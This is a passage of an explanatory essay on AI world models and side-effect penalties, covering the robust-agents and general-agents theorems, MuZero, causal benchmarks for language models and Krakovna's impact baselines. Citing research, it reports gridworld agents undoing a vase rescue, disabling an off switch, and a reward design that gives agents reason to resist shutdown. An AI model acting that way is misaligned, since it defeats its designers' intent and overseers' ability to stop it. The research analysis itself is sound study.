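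The observer finds the remaining probabilities with further queries. With the job running and the load fixed at high, the same method gives a 40% chance of failure. With the load fixed at low, the chance of failure would never reach 10%, so the observer replaces the server that cannot fail with one that is certain to fail. The chance of failure is then q × 6% + (1 − q) × 100%, which falls below 10% when q passes 0.957. The agent stops keeping a spare at that point, and the observer works out the 6% from that value of q. The two rates average to 16.2% only if 30% of the servers have a high load, so the observer learns that share too. The general proof works backward in the same way, from the utility to its direct causes and then to the causes of those.

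An agent that relies on correlations cannot do this well. When the engineers run the job everywhere, the agent expects a failure rate of 7.7% and keeps no spare. It loses an average of 1.62 points instead of 1, a regret of 0.62.

Real agents are rarely optimal, so Richens and Everitt also proved an approximate version, in which the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between q = 0.586 and q = 0.648. The observer's estimate would then be between 15.4% and 17.1% for running the job everywhere, and between 11.2% and 12.4% for running it nowhere. These ranges don't overlap, so the harm is still detectable. At a regret of 0.2 they do overlap, and the observer might miss it. In general, the method adds no false arrows and misses only weak ones, whose effect is about as small as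 the regret. Conversely, a causal model with small errors is enough to find policies with small regret.

*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, an online essay, welcomes the result but objects that the agent is told about each intervention, whereas real agents must notice changes through their sensors. A reply from the paper's side in the comments points out that adapting without this information is harder, so an agent that manages it must have learned the causal model too.

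The essay's other objection is harder to answer. The theorem shows that an observer can compute a causal model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent contains such a model and uses it. The recovered model also depends on which variables the observer asks about. For example, asking about sodium intake and blood pressure gives a different model from asking about diet and life expectancy. Someone checking an agent from outside may still find a model of its behaviour useful, but obtaining one requires querying the agent under a very large number of interventions.

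### Effects outside the reward

The theorem covers only the causes of the agent's utility. Suppose the maintenance job also deletes diagnostic files that another team needs. The files don't affect failures or the cost of spares, so the agent that manages spares can have zero regret even if its model omits them, just as a planner can deliver the box with a model that omits the vase.

The guarantee covers causes that the agent cannot observe, such as a hidden fault that makes servers fail. But the agent may not model effects that leave its utility unchanged, and these include many side effects. Richens and Everitt suggest that causal definitions of harm and deception could use the model that a capable agent must have learned. This would work for harms connected to the reward, but someone would have to supply the missing part of the model for the deleted files.

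The first assumption also limits the result, because planning and side effects both involve actions that change the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that their result can be extended to such actions, and Richens and colleagues later proved a related theorem for general agents.

### When a wrong causal model survives

An agent with a wrong causal model may discover the error from the results of its actions. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies when this happens. The agent assigns probabilities to several causal models. It chooses the action with the best expected payoff, including the value of what it might learn, and then updates the probabilities. If it observes something that none of these models allows, it falls back on models it had ruled out.

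The agent is in a steady state when its best action produces only observations that leave its beliefs unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises each time, as they predicted. Skipping the ritual once would expose the mistake, but they expect a payoff of 9 with the ritual and 0 without it, so they never skip it.

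In another example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects fewer snakes and a payoff of −1, against −2 without the bounty. Instead, people breed cobras for the money, some escape, and his payoff is −5. He cannot explain the extra snakes with his model, so he revises the model and withdraws the bounty.

As long as the engineers keep their habits, the failure rate in the logs stays at 7.7% with the job and 21.1% without it, so a false belief in the job can survive like the belief in the ritual. An agent that runs the job on every server is in the governor's position, since it expects a failure rate of 7.7% and gets 16.2%. It may still draw the wrong conclusion and blame a rise in load, for example, because it has no servers without the job for comparison.

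Halpern and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour eventually settles if chance plays no part and its possible models include the true one, although it may settle on something like the ritual. If chance is involved, it may never settle. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and each wins half the time. It considers only two models. In one, right wins 75% of the time and left 50%, while in the other these figures are swapped. If it keeps choosing right, it wins half the time, which fits the model in which left is better. It switches to left, wins half the time again, and comes to believe that right is better. It goes back and forth forever, because any series of wins and losses is possible under both models, so no result forces it to abandon them.

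In an extended version, the agent suspects that its models are incomplete and assigns a value to being surprised. This encourages experiments mainly when familiar actions produce poor results. The tribe is happy with its sunrises, so it would have little reason to experiment.

A randomised trial on the servers would correct the model. Choosing servers by coin toss stops load from influencing which ones get the job. With about 1,000 servers in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 16.2% and 11.8%, at the usual 5% significance level. It would cause about 44 extra failures, a tenth as many as running the job on every server. An agent has to weigh the harm an experiment would do against what it would learn.

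### Tests of language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about causes, but it is hard to test whether they can distinguish an intervention from a correlation. *Caliper* (2026) cites GPT-4's 62% score on CLadder, a 2023 set of causal questions, and notes that familiar words such as "smoking" and "cancer" might let a model answer correctly without any causal reasoning. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) tested 21 models that are now dated and found that they tended to mistake similar wording for causal explanation.

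*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on repairing simulated systems such as a greenhouse or a data centre. In the main test, the parts of each system had realistic names but randomly assigned causal roles, so the models could not rely on the names to work out what each part did. Each system had about 25 controls, and a model could run up to 15 experiments before recommending a fix. A fix counted as successful if it achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement.

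In one group of systems, as in the maintenance job, the recorded correlation points in the opposite direction to the true effect. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 38% of 60 such systems. GPT-6 Astra fixed 56% and GPT-6.1 Sol 39%, but these two figures come from only six systems, with three attempts at each.

Across all types of system, Claude Opus 5.5 tried a relevant control on its own in 59% of cases, but tested every relevant control in the helpful direction in only 44%. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 94% and 89%, yet only half of its first attempts at a fix worked. It more often lacked the right dose or a second control. A simple program that ranked the controls by correlation and then tested them fixed 51% of the systems, close to GPT-6 Astra's 53%. Correlations are useful for deciding what to test, but a poor basis for choosing a fix without testing.

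Normally the models saw only the latest result and their own notes, though they could also run code on the stored data. When they could see the whole conversation, GPT-6 Astra both fixed the system and explained it correctly in 56% of cases, up from 41%. GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve.

Language models do better when someone else has formulated the causal question. In a separate test by Chen and colleagues, nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of such questions correctly in their best set-up. The hardest decisions in that test were those that required improving one outcome without harming a protected one, which is close to what an agent must do in impact assessment. Interventions were also a weak point in *CCRV-Bench* (2026), which tests causal reasoning about images. Adding constraints to the questions lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy in predicting the results of interventions from 94.2% to 76.6%,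 though it still identified causes correctly 82.3% of the time.

Observational records can even pull a model away from better evidence. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small language models, most with about 25 million parameters, on simulated worlds. He tested them on 50 worlds in which two variables had a negative correlation although one increased the other. Each model saw four records and predicted the effect of an intervention:

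| Records shown | Direction right | Direction reversed | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 29 | 14 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 19 | 13 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 4 | 5 |

The model trained on the mixed records got the direction right in seven of nine worlds once the observations were removed from those records at test time. A model with 0.93 billion parameters showed a similar pattern of reversals, but all of these models are tiny compared with the ones companies deploy. It has not yet been tested whether a large model would make the same mistake if it saw the server logs next to the results of a randomised trial.

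## MuZero and the general agent: how much a good planner must model

The agent that manages spare servers can do its job perfectly with a model that omits the diagnostic files. Two results from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) seem to conflict on how much else a good planner can omit. MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019, plans at a superhuman level with a model that need not resemble the world at all. But a 2025 theorem implies that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned how its whole environment works.

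### How MuZero plans

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, mastered Go, chess and shogi using rules supplied by its programmers, which let it compute the position after any move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which is not given the rules and has to learn from its own play what its moves lead to.

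Earlier programs of this kind often learned to predict the next screen of a video game. Most of what is on a screen has nothing to do with winning, so these models spent much of their capacity on irrelevant detail, and planning with predicted images took too much computation. MuZero doesn't predict images. Its model has three parts:

- The representation function turns what the agent has observed so far into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
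- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the expected reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy, which rates the possible next moves, and a value, which estimates the total reward still to come.

To choose a move, MuZero starts from the hidden state for the current position and uses the dynamics function to simulate sequences of actions. It explores promising moves more often, and it is most likely to play the one it explored most. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games.

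During training, the program takes a position from a recorded game and runs the model forward five steps, using the actions the agent took. At each step it compares the three predictions with targets. The predicted reward should match the reward the agent received. The predicted value should match the final result of a board game or, in Atari, the rewards of the next several steps plus an estimate of the rewards after that. The predicted policy should match the move ratings the search produced at that point. The hidden state has no target, so it doesn't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the screen.

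MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the best earlier program, which had no model, in 42 of them. In Go, its learned model was as useful for planning as the true rules, even when MuZero searched for ten seconds per move after training with searches of about a tenth of a second. Longer searches helped only a little in Atari, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute to a less accurate model.

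MuZero's original dynamics function was deterministic. A later version, Stochastic MuZero, can handle games of chance such as backgammon, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

### Value equivalence and the missing vase

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a theoretical reason why such a model can be enough. Planners of this type repeat one calculation, the Bellman update. For a given policy and a function v that assigns a number to every state, it is

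updated value of s = expected reward for the next step + expected v of the next state

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only these policies and functions gets the same results from either model, even if the models differ in other ways. Grimm and colleagues say their principle helps explain MuZero's success, and a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still describes MuZero's model as value equivalent.

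The robot with the box shows what can get lost when the reward ignores the vase. Here is a full model of the room next to a smaller one that ignores the vase:

| Model | Starting state | Walk straight across | Walk along the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Vase whole | 9 points; box delivered, vase broken (60%) or whole (40%) | 7 points; box delivered, vase whole |
| Full | Vase broken | 9 points; box delivered, vase broken | 7 points; box delivered, vase broken |
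| Merged | Start | 9 points; box delivered | 7 points; box delivered |

The task ends with the delivery, so every state after it has a value of 0. Walking straight from the first state is worth 9 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points in the full model and 9 + 0 = 9 in the merged model. The other updates are also the same in both models, so a robot with the merged model always chooses the best route. More training would not add the vase to the merged model, because the predictions of reward, value and policy are already exact. But the merged model has no state in which the vase is broken, so an impact measure that uses this model cannot detect the damage.

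A learned model can leave out the vase in this way even though the robot's camera shows it clearly, because the training does not require the model to represent it.

Value equivalence allows this merging but doesn't require it. MuZero's hidden state may well contain traces of a vase, since nothing in the training removes them. But training also doesn't teach the dynamics function to update those traces correctly, so the predicted hidden state after a crossing might still represent the vase as whole.

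Deducting 5 points for a broken vase during training solves only part of the problem. The straight route is now worth 9 − 0.6 × 5 = 6 points if the vase is whole and 9 if it is already broken, so the model has to distinguish the two starting states. But it still only has to predict the average loss of 3 points. It would make the same prediction for a 60% chance of breaking the vase as for a guaranteed scratch on the floor with a 3-point penalty. After the delivery, the model can again represent the whole and the broken vase with the same state.

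EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, adds a training target that *Reinforcement Learning* describes as a penalty for any difference between the predicted next hidden state and the one computed from the next observation. This makes the predictions more consistent, but a representation that ignores vases can avoid the penalty entirely.

MuZero's model is also less general than the theory might suggest. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the model is poor at evaluating policies unlike those it was trained on, which limits how much planning can improve the agent's behaviour. The learned policy partly compensates by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. An impact assessment may not have this protection. If its baseline is a delivery robot standing still, the model must predict the results of a policy the robot almost never follows.

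### What an agent with many goals must know

The merged model works only if the planner doesn't need to know whether the vase is broken. Suppose it does, and must use a function v that is 1 when the vase is broken and 0 otherwise. In the full model, the expected value of v after a straight crossing is 0.6. The merged model has to assign a single value of v to "box delivered", so it cannot be right for both this route and the route along the wall. Each added function rules out more models. With one such function for every state, and policies that try every action, only models with the true transition probabilities remain.

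An agent that must achieve many goals is in a similar position, because "get the vase broken" and "keep the vase whole" require different predictions. The general-agents theorem of Richens and colleagues makes this precise. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can observe every state, that the transition probabilities stay the same over time, and that every state can be reached from every other.

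A goal in this setting is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen at some point and then turning on the dishwasher in the next step. Its depth n is the number of subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the permitted failure rate. If the best agent succeeds at a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

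Under these assumptions, an observer can work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose that he wants to know how often the straight route breaks the vase, and that the robot can replace broken vases from a cupboard. He gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

1. Start by walking straight. Then, in ten further straight crossings, each with a whole vase in the way, break at most k vases.
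2. Start by walking along the wall. Then, in ten such crossings, break more than k vases.

The robot's first move shows which alternative it has chosen. If the true probability is 60%, the chance of breaking at most five vases is 36.7%, and the chance of breaking at most six is 61.8%. The best possible robot therefore picks the second alternative when k is 5 or less and the first when k is 6 or more. To estimate the probability, the observer raises k until the choice changes, subtracts one half from that k and divides by the number of crossings, which gives 5.5/10 = 55%. With 100 crossings, the choice changes at k = 60 and the estimate is 59.5%.

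A less reliable robot gives a less precise estimate. With a permitted failure rate of 0.5, it may choose any alternative that is at least half as likely as the better one. It could then switch at five, six or seven vases, and the estimate would be 45%, 55% or 65%.

For a transition with true probability p, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

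Each crossing adds two subgoals, and the first move adds one, so ten crossings make a goal of depth 21. For p = 0.6, the largest possible errors in percentage points are:

| Permitted failure rate | Depth 21 | Depth 201 | Depth 2,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.3 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 21.9 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 49.0 | 15.5 | 4.9 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one must have quite accurate knowledge of its environment if it maintains that performance on very long goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent without an explicit model does not avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works. The good regulator theorem, an influential result from 1970, is known for a similar conclusion, but they object that it proves much less, because a controller that always takes the same action could count as a "model" under it.

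The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the straight route broke a vase once in a thousand crossings, the best possible robot would expect no breakages in 100 crossings and would choose the first alternative even at k = 0. It would make the same choices for any probability below about 0.7%. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn some unlikely transitions. Such transitions, such as a small chance of a fire, may matter most in impact assessment.

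The model also contains limited information about causes. If two variables change in the same step, the transition probabilities usually aren't enough to determine which one influences the other. An agent can therefore achieve every goal in one environment without the causal knowledge that, by the robust-agents theorem, it would need to adapt to interventions.

### Agents that look one step ahead

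The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals all concern the next step. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. If walking straight breaks the vase more often than walking along the wall, the agent can choose correctly without knowing whether the probabilities are 60% and 0% or 6% and 1%.

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about a transition probability from the choices of an agent like this. Their argument uses an environment where every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't rule out any value between 0 and 1. Longer goals reveal more because the agent must weigh several attempts against each other, which requires the actual probabilities.

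### Reading a model out of an agent

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals up to depth 50, the average error fell from 15.7 percentage points for the least-trained agents to 3.4 for the most-trained. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average.

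These agents had learned explicit world models from the random steps and used them to plan. The method had no access to these models, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour when the agent has one. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would also learn one. The theorem implies that it would if it met the theorem's conditions, but results from a 20-state environment are little evidence of how closely real agents meet them.

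Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the conditions. The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. An agent that chooses between the two alternatives by coin toss picks the better one half the time, so it always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. His error bound is also larger. For the vase, with a failure rate of 0.1 and 100 crossings, it is 7.8 percentage points instead of 5.2.

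More surprisingly, the result extends to environments that the agent cannot fully observe, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals still refer to the true states. A robot that cannot see the vase behind its box may still have to choose between breaking at most five vases and breaking more than five. It can choose well only if it knows the odds, although it will never find out whether it succeeded. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. If the goal is "the camera shows a whole vase" and the camera always shows the same picture, the agent doesn't need to know anything about vases.

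The second kind of goal is more realistic when considering side effects, because people usually train and judge an agent by what they or its sensors can observe. Damage that nobody sees may therefore affect none of the goals.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough to estimate the probability that the vase breaks. In the original method, "exactly six breakages in ten crossings" covers 210 different orders of events. His goals have only two alternatives, such as breaking the vase r times in a row or crossing ten times in a row without breaking it. If the true probability is 60%, the best possible robot prefers the breakages up to r = 17 and the safe crossings from r = 18, which puts the probability between 59.1% and 60.1%. But where the preference switches, each alternative has only about a one in ten thousand chance of success. A robot could excel at every task people would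 give it and still choose badly between two such unlikely goals, so it is doubtful that ordinary competence implies the competence this method requires.

### The smallest model that still predicts

MuZero's training can discard whatever doesn't affect the reward. A stricter requirement is that the model predict everything the agent will observe. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how small such a model can be. This matters in practice because developers may want to test an agent in a simulated world before releasing it, and detailed simulations take a lot of computation. The title refers to the thought experiment of a brain in a vat, which cannot tell that a computer is producing everything it experiences. Similarly, a simulation only has to give the right probabilities for the outcomes that reach the agent after any series of actions.

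One can shrink a model that uses the entire history as its state by grouping all histories that lead to the same predictions, whatever the agent does next. Suppose the vase cracks at the first knock and shatters at the second, and the camera can distinguish only shattered vases from unshattered ones. A vase that the robot knocked once at nine will behave the same from now on as one it knocked once at noon, so the two histories belong in one group. An untouched vase belongs in a second group and a shattered one in a third, so the histories reduce to three states: "whole", "cracked" and "broken".

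Rosas and colleagues prove that this grouping, called the ε-transducer, is the smallest model whose state contains only information from the past. Merging all equivalent states in any other model of this kind produces the ε-transducer. So there is a definite minimum amount of history that a predictor has to keep, though that amount may be large or hard to determine.

If a model also contains hidden facts that the agent could not work out from its history, merging equivalent states may not make the model as small as possible, and two such models of the same world may still differ after merging. Finite models can always be reduced to the minimum number of states if negative "probabilities" are allowed, but the resulting model is very hard to interpret and can't be simulated, because no event can happen with a probability of −0.1. Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single world model is best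 for every purpose.

The smallest predictive model can be a poor choice for explaining the past. Whether a robot or a cat knocked over a vase, the vase is just as cracked and the future looks the same, so the model represents both histories with the same state. It predicts perfectly but no longer contains the information needed to decide who caused the damage. Rosas and colleagues examine models that can run backwards from a bad outcome to the events that led to it, and find that this is possible only under special conditions.

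The grouping also depends on what counts as an outcome. If the camera shows broken vases, the model must predict them even when they don't affect the reward, which is an improvement on value equivalence. But the robot may never observe a neighbour woken by the crash. A test environment can reproduce the robot's observations perfectly and still omit the neighbour, so the developers wouldn't see that harm in the test. They can include harm to bystanders among the outcomes only if they think of it beforehand.

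### Would a general agent know about the vase?

MuZero and the general-agents theorem are compatible, because MuZero learns a separate model for each game, with a single reward, while the theorem concerns agents with many goals. The theorem only partly supports the inference that, because a general agent must be able to predict side effects, they will stop being a concern as agents become more general.

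The theorem takes the description of the states as given, and the goals it covers are about those states. If the description includes the vase, some of the goals are about breaking or sparing it, and a competent agent must know the odds of each outcome. But if all of a robot's goals are about where boxes end up, the theorem applies to a smaller description that records only the positions of the robot and the box. It then doesn't guarantee that the robot knows anything about vases. Adding more delivery goals would not change this unless the vase affected deliveries, for instance because the robot could slip on broken glass.

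An agent whose goals cover varied subjects needs to model more of the world to do well. A household robot that people ask to dust shelves, pack for a move and arrange flowers can hardly do well without learning that vases break. This is a good reason to expect that broadly useful agents will be able to predict many ordinary side effects. It is a weaker reason to expect them to predict effects on things that no one sets as a goal, such as the diagnostic files that only another team uses.

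The assumption that every state can be reached from every other is a more serious restriction, and it is why the example needed a cupboard full of spare vases. If the vase is irreplaceable, the robot can't try ten crossings with a whole vase, and an observer can learn from the either-or goals only whether a single crossing is more likely than not to break it. Comparing the breakage with a lottery whose odds are known might give a finer estimate, but the theorem doesn't cover this case. The guarantee therefore excludes irreversible damage, which is often the most important thing to predict in an impact assessment.

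An agent may not act on the knowledge it has. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem, like the robust-agents theorem, does not show that the agent uses its model to plan. A robot could choose correctly in every test about broken vases and still take a path that breaks a vase when asked to deliver a box, because the delivery goal does not mention the vase.

Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents so that overseers can check plans in environments they don't understand well. The extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long goals, which is also when the agent's mistakes become more dangerous. But extracting a full model requires asking the agent many questions. The room with the vase has 18 states and two actions, so there are 18 × 2 × 18 = 648 possible transitions. With goals of 100 crossings, finding the point where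 the agent's choice changes takes about seven questions per transition, or about 4,500 in all. Adding ten yes-or-no facts about the room raises the number of possible transitions to about 680 million. An overseer would have to limit the questions to the few transitions that matter, and could discover the risk to the vase only if the description of the room already included the vase.

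## A vase on a conveyor belt: what would have happened otherwise

An overseer could include the vase in the description of the room, extract accurate odds for every action, and still not know how much an agent had changed. Suppose an intact vase is standing beside a conveyor belt. The agent made a large difference if it lifted the vase off the belt just before the vase would have fallen and broken, but none if a cleaner put the vase there the day before. The vase, the belt and the agent may be in the same positions in both cases, so the overseer can't tell from their positions how much the agent changed.

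Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) built two test cases around conveyor belts in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In one, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. In the other, a belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. People would want the agent to take the vase off the belt and leave the sushi on it.

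### Three baselines

At each step, Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward at time t = task reward − β × d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here sₜ is the actual state, bₜ is the baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β sets how heavily the difference counts. Write I(s) for the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step. The researchers compared three baselines:

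| Baseline | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | bₜ = s₀ | The world as it was when the agent started |
| Never acted | bₜ = Iᵗ(s₀), with I applied t times | The world now if the agent had done nothing since the start |
| Stepwise inaction | bₜ = I(sₜ₋₁) | The world now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action |

A crude measure shows how the baselines differ. It adds one point if the vase or the sushi ends up in a different condition, intact or gone, from the baseline. For the first two rows of the table above, the comparison happens once, after the belt has carried everything to its end. For stepwise inaction, it happens after every action, with the belt running on in both worlds while the agent stands idle.

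| What the agent does | Starting state | Never acted | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the sushi for the customer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the sushi off the belt | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lifts the vase off and leaves it there | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lifts the vase off, then puts it back | 1 | 0 | 2 |

When the baseline is the starting state, the agent avoids the penalty by taking the customer's food away. Krakovna and colleagues call it interference when an agent prevents a change that it did not cause and that is unrelated to its task. The penalty itself creates this problem, because an agent without one has no reason to touch the dish.

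With the never-acted baseline, the comparison world contains a broken vase. Rescuing the vase makes the actual world differ from that one, and once the agent has collected its reward, it can remove the difference by putting the vase back on the belt. Undoing the effects of one's own actions in this way is called offsetting. Stepwise inaction avoids it. The rescue brings a one-point penalty, which the reward outweighs, and the intact vase then becomes part of the baseline, so putting it back brings another one-point penalty.

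The two belts work in almost the same way, since each carries an object to a place where it ceases to exist. Both endings count as damage under the starting-state baseline and as normal under the never-acted baseline. Neither baseline includes the fact that people want the sushi eaten and the vase saved.

Krakovna defended this omission under her forum name, Vika, in the discussion of *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). A baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what should happen, so that the agent isn't penalized for effects it didn't cause. If someone dies while the agent does nothing, the death is not part of the agent's impact. A person who walks past a drowning child could make the same defence, and many people would reject it. Under this approach, any duty to rescue has to come from the task reward, as it does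 for the vase.

### Relative reachability

The crude measure works only if someone has already picked out the vase or the sushi as the thing to watch. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no such choice, and based it on which states the agent can still reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. With γ = 1, only the chance of ever getting there matters.

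One could simply penalise the difficulty of returning to the baseline, 1 − R(s; b). But this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as return is impossible, so an agent that has broken one vase has nothing more to lose by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of reachability over all states x in the set of states S:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

Consider a room with two vases, which the agent can break but not repair. The room has four states, and with γ = 1 each entry below is 1 if the agent can get from the state on the left to the state at the top:

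| From | Both intact | Only left broken | Only right broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only left broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only right broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose both vases are intact in the baseline. An agent that breaks the left one can no longer reach two of the four states, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of them, so the penalty is 3/4 = 0.75. The simpler penalty would be 1 in both cases.

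Now suppose a visitor would have broken the right vase, but the agent's actions cause the left one to break instead. The penalty is 0.25, because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only the right vase is broken. Just counting the reachable states would show no difference, since there are two either way.

The penalty grows very slowly as more vases break, though. If each vase can only be whole or broken, the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so breaking a hundred is penalized less than twice as much as breaking one. Giving some states more weight could help, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from human feedback, but the measure would then depend on people's preferences.

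### What the gridworld agents did

The researchers tested the penalties in gridworlds, which are small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. Besides the two belts, they used a room where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, while a slightly longer one pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. With relative reachability at γ = 0.99, the trained agents behaved as follows:

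| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Never acted | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi belt | Usually leaves the sushi | Takes the sushi off | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the sushi |
| Vase belt | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the vase safe | Puts the vase back | Keeps the vase safe |
| Box | Pushes it into the corner | Pushes it right | Pushes it right | Pushes it right |

The simpler penalty failed the box test with every baseline. Whichever way it pushes the box, the agent ends up on the far side and cannot restore the original arrangement, so both routes receive the maximum penalty.

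If the agent had never acted, the vase would already be broken. After rescuing the vase, the agent would need a few steps to break it, so states with a broken vase are slightly less reachable than in this baseline. That difference incurs a small penalty, which the agent removes by breaking the vase, offsetting its rescue. With γ = 1 the number of steps doesn't matter, so an agent penalized only for losses of reachability did not offset. But that penalty also ignores every change the agent could reverse, however long the reversal would take.

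In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached the goal. With the never-acted baseline, agents disabled the switch when their penalty counted only lost options, but left it alone when the penalty also counted gained options. However, penalising gains makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

These experiments are weak evidence that the penalties would work elsewhere. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, agents without a penalty already scored 0.8 on the sushi belt and 0.98 on the vase belt, so of these three tests only the box test shows much benefit. The researchers also gave the agents a perfect simulator of what would happen if they did nothing. For each penalty, they chose the β that worked best according to the designer's true preferences, which the agents never saw.

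A designer who cannot score side effects this way has to choose β differently. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna suggested starting with a high β, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent does something useful. She acknowledged that this could skip the range in which the agent is useful and also avoids side effects.

### Delayed effects and the open door

If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break no matter what the agent did next, so it is also broken in the stepwise baseline. Without a correction, the agent is never penalized for dropping it.

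The correction is an inaction rollout, in which the agent simulates doing nothing from both the current state and the baseline state, then compares the two futures. The vase breaks in only one of them, so the agent is penalized as soon as it lets go. Krakovna and colleagues weight the comparison at each later step k by (1 − γ)γᵏ. With the crude measure and γ = 0.99, the agent receives 97% of the full penalty if the vase breaks after 3 steps, 37% if it breaks after 100, and less than 1% if it breaks after 500. Slow damage therefore has almost no weight, even when the simulation runs long enough to include it.

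Even a perfect rollout is not enough. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go to a shop and opens the front door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

With stepwise inaction and the crude measure, the agent gets a one-point penalty for opening the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout. The broken vase is then the default, so leaving adds no penalty. Closing the door does not remove the first point and adds a second, because an intact vase now differs from the baseline. With the never-acted baseline, the agent gets a one-point penalty if it leaves the door open and none if it closes it.

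Closing the door is offsetting, just like putting the rescued vase back on the belt, but people want the door closed. Krakovna and colleagues explain the difference by the purpose of the task. Keeping the vase from breaking is the point of taking it off the belt, whereas opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop. They favoured stepwise inaction in 2018 because it removes every incentive to offset, but in 2020 they recommended the never-acted baseline and relied on the task reward to protect the results people want. If the agent earns a reward in every state where the vase is intact, and not just for lifting it off the belt, the agent no longer gains by putting it back.

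This solution asks a lot of whoever writes the reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections:

- States in which the task is complete can still have bad side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept them.
- Some tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns rewards bit by bit as it goes along.
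- An agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

Listing the wanted results may also be impractical. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, described an AI that finds a cure for cancer. People then live longer and do countless things they would not have done if the AI had never acted. Krakovna agreed that writing all such effects into a reward would be hard.

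### The future-tasks method

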